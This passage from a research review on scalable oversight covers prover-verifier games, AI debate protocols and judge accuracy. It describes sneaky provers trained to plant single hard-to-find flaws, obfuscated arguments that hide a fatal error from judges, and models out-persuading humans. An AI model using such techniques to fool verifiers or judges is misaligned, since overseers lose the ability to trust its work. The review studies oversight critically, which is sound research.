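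Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for legibility directly. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score them. A prompt tells the prover whether to be helpful, by solving the problem correctly, or sneaky, by writing a wrong solution that looks right. Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Researchers know the right answers, so they can label every solution.
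2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data.
4. Both models return to their starting weights and the next round begins, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

The reward that worked best first compares a solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Let $V'$ be the difference:

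$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution that scores 0.4 above average gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.4 and the helpful prover a reward of −0.4. In either role, the prover is penalised for a solution that doesn't convince the verifier, whether the solution is right or wrong.

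The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive them, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. The number generally rose from round to round. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until a late round. Kirchner and colleagues tested only a few kinds of attack, so the verifiers might not resist others.

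The capability gap between prover and verifier also mattered. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers with illegible solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also warn that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

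### What legibility training did for people

The effects carried over to people, although no person took part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds, and collected about 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the improvement did not come only from the prover being right more often.

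By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model and about as legible. The method therefore preserved the legibility that was lost when training for correctness alone, but it did not make the stronger model easier to check than the original.

The same training also produced better deceptions. Sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work. Contractors caught fewer sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. This result comes from a flawed pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

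Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers with no assigned role, rewarding them only for the verifier's score. This is closer to how developers usually train models on a judge's approval. The verifiers generally became more robust, but the same pilot study found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged the solutions. The evidence for better legibility comes from training that rewarded correctness as well as persuasion. That training requires known answers, which an overseer of a superhuman model would often lack.

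Legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss by dividing the prover's work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

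| Accuracy on 1,024 test problems | |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the decoupled method lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

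In both studies, legibility depended on what the researchers rewarded. The model trained only for correctness became harder to check as it became more capable, so greater capability doesn't guarantee clearer explanations.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The argument about primes works because Bob can work out which of Alice's counts is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a kind of dishonest argument that removes this ability. They had been running debates between people, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that these were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to fix several problems, but they had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

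*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from Barnes in which two debaters argue about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two huge primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters know from quick tests that the number isn't prime, but neither has enough computing power to find its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false claim.

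To the judge, a true argument with a million steps looks the same as an obfuscated false one, because the opponent fails to name an error in either. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw, dishonest debaters can win by obfuscating, but if the judge rejects all such arguments, honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument.

Asking for the whole argument in steps a person can check is not practical either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short. Debaters therefore have to split the problem into parts and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible.

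*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes another remedy, cross-examination. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it whether some statement is true. This catches an opponent that changes its answers to suit the argument. It doesn't help with the million ranges, because the dishonest debater doesn't know which one contains the factor and can give the same answer every time.

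Obfuscated arguments could lower accuracy and also keep it from rising as debaters get stronger. Stronger debaters can factor larger numbers, so some arguments that used to be obfuscated no longer are. But a stronger dishonest debater can respond by choosing a larger number, which takes very little computation. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the dishonest strategy as computationally efficient, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem. On questions with this structure, making both debaters stronger could leave the honest one with no advantage.

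It is still unclear how common such questions are. The story questions in most debate experiments leave little room for obfuscation, since a short quotation often settles them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves open whether the problem arises in practice, to be tested in future debates on harder questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to solve the problem with a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to verify. The prover earns a reward for exposing bad estimates.

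Suppose the prover offers 100 claims to support its conclusion, and exactly one is false. If neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each claim a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't exploit this, because it can't pick a claim for which 99% is clearly wrong. Yet the estimates give the judge no reason to believe the conclusion, which requires all 100 claims to be true. Picking one claim and splitting it in the same way doesn't help the prover. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' idealised version with $q$ claims, the estimator's error after a second such split is at most $1/q^2$, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

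The difficulty is that an honest prover with 100 true and necessary claims can get the same response. The estimator again assigns 99% to each, and the prover can show only that each estimate is one point too low. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments whose conclusions survive small doubts about each part. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, list this among the conditions for the theoretical guarantees:

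- small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't drastically change the verdict on the main one (stability);
- a limited number of successive splits can reduce a true claim to parts that a trusted verifier can check;
- the estimator responds as well as possible to the way the prover splits its claims.

The protocol can support a true answer only if there is a stable argument for it. A proof in which every step is essential isn't stable, so the prover would have to find a different argument for the same conclusion. Some true answers may have no stable argument, and even an honest and capable prover couldn't defend those under the protocol.

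Guan and Hou also tested whether language models can learn to debate this way. They used the QuALITY stories, and their prover and estimator both started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. More capable commercial models acted as the trusted verifier. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, updating it once for every five updates to the estimator.

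Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's estimates were close to 50% at every stage, although it had access to the story. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. It often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, which made the verifier's feedback noisy and gave the estimator less to learn from. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

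Guan and Hou conclude that the conditions break down in training because the protocol's incentives don't match what reinforcement learning can teach. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for that is weak, because all the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they list model size and computing power among their limitations. They also write in the abstract that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation.

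The study also did not test obfuscated arguments, since none of its debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. It is evidence that this protocol is hard to train with small models. It would take a test with larger models and planted errors to find out whether capable models could learn the protocol, and whether it would then stop them from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

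## Which judges and tasks let a stronger model help

Judges fail on obfuscated arguments because no debater can find the flaw. They can also fail after a debater has pointed out a flaw, as they did on Kenton and colleagues' logic task. How often they fail in this second way depends on what the judge lacks.

### Missing facts and missing skill

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information that debaters can supply. If the judge must decide whether a character knew about a theft, one verified quotation in which she discusses it may be enough to answer the question. Better debaters find that quotation more often, and the judge only has to read it.

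A judge that can see a whole mathematics problem but can't solve it has a skill gap. A debater may correctly object that one step divides by zero, but the judge must follow the algebra to confirm this. If it can't, a confident false objection is just as convincing, and making the debaters more skilled may help both sides equally. This would explain why Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped mainly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

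A 2024 experiment tested for the same trend in mathematics, using models with no debate training. It paired the right answers to 100 grade-school problems with generated wrong answers. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in single-turn debates before four model judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

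However, the judges' rankings of the debaters evidently did not track mathematical ability. Both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence about what abler debaters could do. But a skill gap between judges and debaters could produce such rankings, because a judge can't reward better mathematics that it doesn't recognise.

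*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used much harder questions, many of them at graduate level, and kept only those on which exactly one of two strong models was right. After a debate, two much weaker judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time on average, no better than a coin toss. They scored 57.0% when the two models argued without seeing each other's arguments. The judge's ability made a large difference. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 64% and 69% with the two pairs of debaters, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B scored 50% and 47%.

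A judge may also lack facts that the debaters cannot prove. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so the judge had to weigh their claims against what it already knew.

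| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B knew a fair amount before the debate, but its accuracy fell to about chance afterwards. It read each debate in both orders, so a habit of favouring the first or last speaker would also have put its accuracy near 50%.

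### When the judge can check only a few claims

If the judge has to decide which facts to check, closing even an information gap takes some skill. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a tool checked every quotation automatically. A small experiment in 2026 instead gave the judge a limited number of checks. It used 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. The debaters, both Llama 3.3 70B, could read a description of the world. The judge could not, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim.

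| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes in a smaller set of 39 debates.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors came from bad answers to its checks. One check was whether the text described a government as having paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The checking model should have output that the text didn't address the question, but its output was "no", which made the honest debater look wrong. A better checking model would prevent such errors.

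The 8B judge made a different kind of error. In about 80% of its new errors, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took this as support for the debater's conclusion. Because the judge reasoned badly from correct facts, the skill gap made it harder to close the information gap.

These results may not apply to harder debates. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so the false arguments must have been easy to recognise, and checking could raise its accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

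### Debate on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested the skill gap with newer models to find out when debate closes it. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

In both debate and consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. In debate, a critic first decided whether it agreed with that answer, and then both models gave speeches in two rounds. Both protocols used the same answers, so any difference between them came from the speeches.

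| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
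| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three improvements are statistically significant. The last two results are compatible with no effect, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

Debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the problem itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's lead fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the more robust estimate.

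Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. The share of correct answers they rejected changed little. A critic might name an input on which a program would fail, or a grid that broke the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct answers when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's opening made it accept 33.3 points more of the correct answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

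Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings where debate helped and those where it didn't. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The judges also responded differently to criticism. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings nearly always worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

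Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their results, not an established law.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. On code, using two independent consultants instead of one did not detectably improve results for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

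To test how much the result depended on the judge, Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's debates to a judge as large as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, because the critic had already brought the smaller judge up to the larger one's level.

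The researchers later added three mathematics pairings, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. One was the gpt-oss pair, which had not benefited on code. Its judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate avoided the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence but did no better than the answer alone. The larger Qwen pair did benefit, with its judge scoring 0.690 after debate and 0.641 from the answer alone.

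### A critic that is free to agree

Another debate researcher objected that this protocol isn't really adversarial. The critic can agree with the proposer, and both debaters can see the reasoning behind its choice, so it resembles an elaborate grading system more than a contest. Scalable oversight also has to work when a capable model argues for something false.

The researchers accepted that their debate was not adversarial. They chose the format to make the comparison with consultancy fairer, since neither protocol forces a model to defend an answer it believes is wrong. They plan to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one.

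The objection is more serious because the judges followed the critic so closely. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, but the researchers also suspect that judges often just approve the critic's view while appearing to check it. Such a judge can give better verdicts when the critic is honest and capable, but it would offer little protection against a dishonest critic.

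The same critic worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it can give different scores to judges that guess at random but accept answers at different rates. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the researchers calculated that random judges with the observed acceptance rates would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference is far too small to explain the 14-point improvement.

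### When the benchmark stays the same

Judge accuracy can rise just because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions. In practice, people give stronger models harder work, so mistakes may become common again.

A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions. To compare the models fairly, they measured error detection on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while stronger ones built consistent arguments on an early mistake.

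Harder problems caused a different kind of failure. The checking models accepted fewer correct solutions, but did not consistently get better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that in 39.1% of the cases where a checker wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, it had solved the problem itself for comparison and got it wrong.

The next table uses the two rejection rates from that study. The other inputs are hypothetical.

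| | Weak model, original tasks | Strong model, original tasks | Strong model, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are correct | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 68% | 17% | 17% |
| Judge accuracy | 79.0% | 89.9% | 57.5% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 26% | 9% | 46% |

On the original tasks, the strong model is safer to use because fewer of its accepted answers are wrong. But this comes from the model's own accuracy, since the judge catches a much smaller share of its errors than of the weaker model's. When the tasks are hard enough that the strong model is wrong half the time, nearly half of its accepted answers are wrong. The true share may be higher, because the judge would probably accept fewer correct answers on harder tasks.

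*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results on checking difficult work. Three models checked their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper suggests that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But a checker that approved every step would be right as often as the steps were correct, so the result shows only that these models did better than approving everything. It also doesn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one, because each model checked its own work.

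### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would keep the judge, its instructions and the protocol fixed, and plot two curves of the judge's results as the supervised model gets stronger. The first would use the same questions for every model, to show whether a stronger model makes a given question easier to judge. The second would use harder questions for stronger models, so that each model is wrong equally often, which is closer to how people use stronger models. Both curves should show the judge's results on correct and wrong answers separately.

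Difficulty matters even when researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, because a debater that can't identify the right answer may not find the best evidence for it. Researchers could match difficulty to each debater by measuring how often it solves the questions alone. None of the debate experiments described so far raises the difficulty this way.

Saturated tasks, where scores are already near the maximum, can flatten or reverse a curve. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before Carro and colleagues' debates, so debate could raise accuracy by at most 7 points but could lower it by many more. Saturation also makes error detection hard to measure. If a model answers 95% of 120 questions correctly, the judge sees only six wrong answers, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the rejection rate by 17 points.

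Two-option questions also flatten curves, because a guess is right half the time. A judge that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with two options and 55% with four. If it knows 60% instead, its score rises by 10 points with two options and 15 with four.

Narrowing the choice to two can also make debate look more useful than it is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weak judges were right 19.6% of the time when they chose alone from all the options, and 49.2% of the time after a debate that had narrowed the choice to two answers. A better baseline would show the judge both answers without the arguments. Outside an experiment, an overseer usually can't assume that one of the two answers is right.

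That study selected questions on which two models disagreed, which creates another problem for measuring a trend. Each pair of models produces its own set of questions, and stronger models will tend to disagree on harder ones. A curve across such pairs would mix the effect of better debaters with that of different questions.

Errors in a benchmark matter more as models approach a perfect score. Suppose a set of tests rejects 5% of correct programs. If a strong model writes correct programs 98% of the time, the tests record about 7% of its programs as wrong, and most of those are actually correct. A judge that accepts those correct programs is marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues found such errors in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Their automated review flagged 57% of the tasks for unclear specifications or faulty tests. In their earlier experiments on that benchmark, judges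 appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute the increase to the flawed tasks rather than to debate.

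## Human judges of AI debates: mixed results

Debate has made human judges more accurate in some experiments but had no effect in others. Much of the difference comes from how much the judges could find out without the debaters. Experiments with human judges are also weaker evidence about stronger models than experiments with model judges, because researchers have rarely shown people debates in which the debaters differ in strength.

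### Readers who could check the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Writers had 500 characters, could add as many as three short quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a reader chose the answer they had defended.

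The readers were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each story. They alternated between three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, and the story with both quotations and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best when only quotations were added, so the arguments didn't help. The time limit probably wasn't the cause, since pilot tests with 60 to 120 seconds gave nearly the same results. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer had responded to the other.

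*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether arguments and counter-arguments help human judges choose correct answers. New writers wrote counter-arguments to existing arguments, and 16 judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment. With only the story and quotations, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the payment scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

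This is a demanding test of debate because both groups of judges had quotations chosen to support each side and could look up the context, so the debate could help only through the reasoning it added. Khan and colleagues later found, similarly, that a model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

### Judges who depended on the debaters

Debate did much better once researchers hid the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

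$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the penalty discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even someone who could read the story could reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

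The scores are less encouraging than the accuracies. A judge who stopped immediately with a 50–50 guess would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so by this measure consultancy was worse than guessing. Judges lost points for extra rounds but many more for confident mistakes, and they were overconfident whenever they gave an answer more than a 90% chance.

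Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo and used the best of 16 candidate arguments. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. After five weeks of practice rounds, each judge received 47 test questions. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with the question alone.

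These judges were also fairly well calibrated: their confidence roughly matched how often they were right, though in debates they tended to be too cautious. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. An overseer could use the judges' confidence to decide which questions need a closer look.

Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

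### Human debaters compared with GPT-4

If weak arguments for the right answer cause most errors, stronger debaters might make human judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has the most direct evidence on this, because its human judges evaluated debates and consultancies by GPT-4 as well as by humans. GPT-4 argued less well than the humans. Judges rated it well below the human debaters at responding to an opponent, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

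| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 80% | 74% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 74% | about 88% (calculated) |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 87% | 60% |
| New quotations per round of debate | 127 characters | 362 characters |

The researchers take this as evidence that better arguers improve debate and harm consultancy, the same pattern that Khan and colleagues later found with model judges. The figures fit that reading, but the samples are too small to establish it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports no significant difference between either GPT-4 condition and either human one. If each session counts as independent, the margin of error is about 10 points for the 6-point rise in debate and about 13 for the 6-point fall in consultancy. Even the combined 12-point contrast could be due to chance.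 Researchers would need roughly 670 judgments of each kind of debater to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78% to 84%, and this experiment had 87 and 154.

The researchers also tested the conditions at different times. Human debates began in February 2023, they added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. GPT-4 also differed from the people it replaced in more than skill, because its training had probably made it reluctant or unable to lie well. That would explain why judges were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer than a right one. Part of the apparent harm from stronger consultants may therefore come from this difference in lying rather than from the difference in skill.

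The researchers also examined the wrong verdicts. In 46% of those from human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of those from human consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would presumably hide it better. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts under each protocol. They also don't account for dishonest debaters becoming more skilled too. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments that track accuracy as debaters get better.

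Some of the errors in debates had little to do with the debaters. In 38% of all debate errors, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In an overlapping 33%, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left no time for a reply. Requiring one more round could prevent many of these errors without any improvement in the models.

### Judges who already have an opinion

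Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones, and asked them to decide whether specific claims about it were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in each debate and one in each consultancy, citing sources that the researchers had supplied. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

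| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the 4.7-point difference was not significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The differences vary because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' abstract presents the 15.2 and 4.7 as gains in accuracy, which wrongly suggests that debate helped mainstream judges much more.

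Human judges also tend to side with a consultant, so consultancy is a weak baseline for them as well as for agreeable model judges. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 73% of sessions. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

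All of these human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

Carro and colleagues also showed people their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies. Across these experiments, 507 participants each judged a single debate or consultancy. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

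Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is large, but accuracy started below chance, and judges who were guessing would tend to score closer to 50% when they answered again. The percentages correspond to 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies. With so few judges, neither the final 57.6% nor debate's 9-point lead over consultancy clearly exceeds what chance would produce. The result is better evidence that a debate can move people away from false beliefs than that people judge reliably after one.

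Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

A judge's prior beliefs can also undermine simpler forms of oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tested. People also became more confident in wrong answers after researching them online, so more information doesn't guarantee a better verdict if people use it to support the answer they are judging.

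### Persuasion without an opponent

An AI that persuades people better than any human would seem to threaten debate as well as consultancy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who argued for it.

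The AI models shifted agreement by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. They beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

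Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They coached the debaters, partly by showing them what the AI would have written in their place, but the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply in a conversation.

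This experiment differs from debate in two ways that matter for oversight. First, the proposals had no correct answer, so a shift in agreement was neither an error nor an improvement. Second, nobody argued the other side. In a debate between two copies of the same AI, greater persuasiveness would help both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether it would help the honest side more.

The results are more relevant to consultancy and to ordinary chatbots, which also talk to one person with no opponent. They also support keeping the length limits that debate experiments use. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 100 words per turn, about a third of what the unrestricted AI wrote in each reply. When both debaters have the same limit, a dishonest one can't win by making more claims than its opponent has room to answer.

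### Why the results disagree

The size of debate's benefit depends heavily on the comparison.

| Study | Judges without the debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 74.8%, with story and quotations | 72.2% | Not tested |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | About 50%, with the question alone | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, with the question alone | 88% | 78% |
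| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, from prior knowledge | 70.1% | 60.0% |
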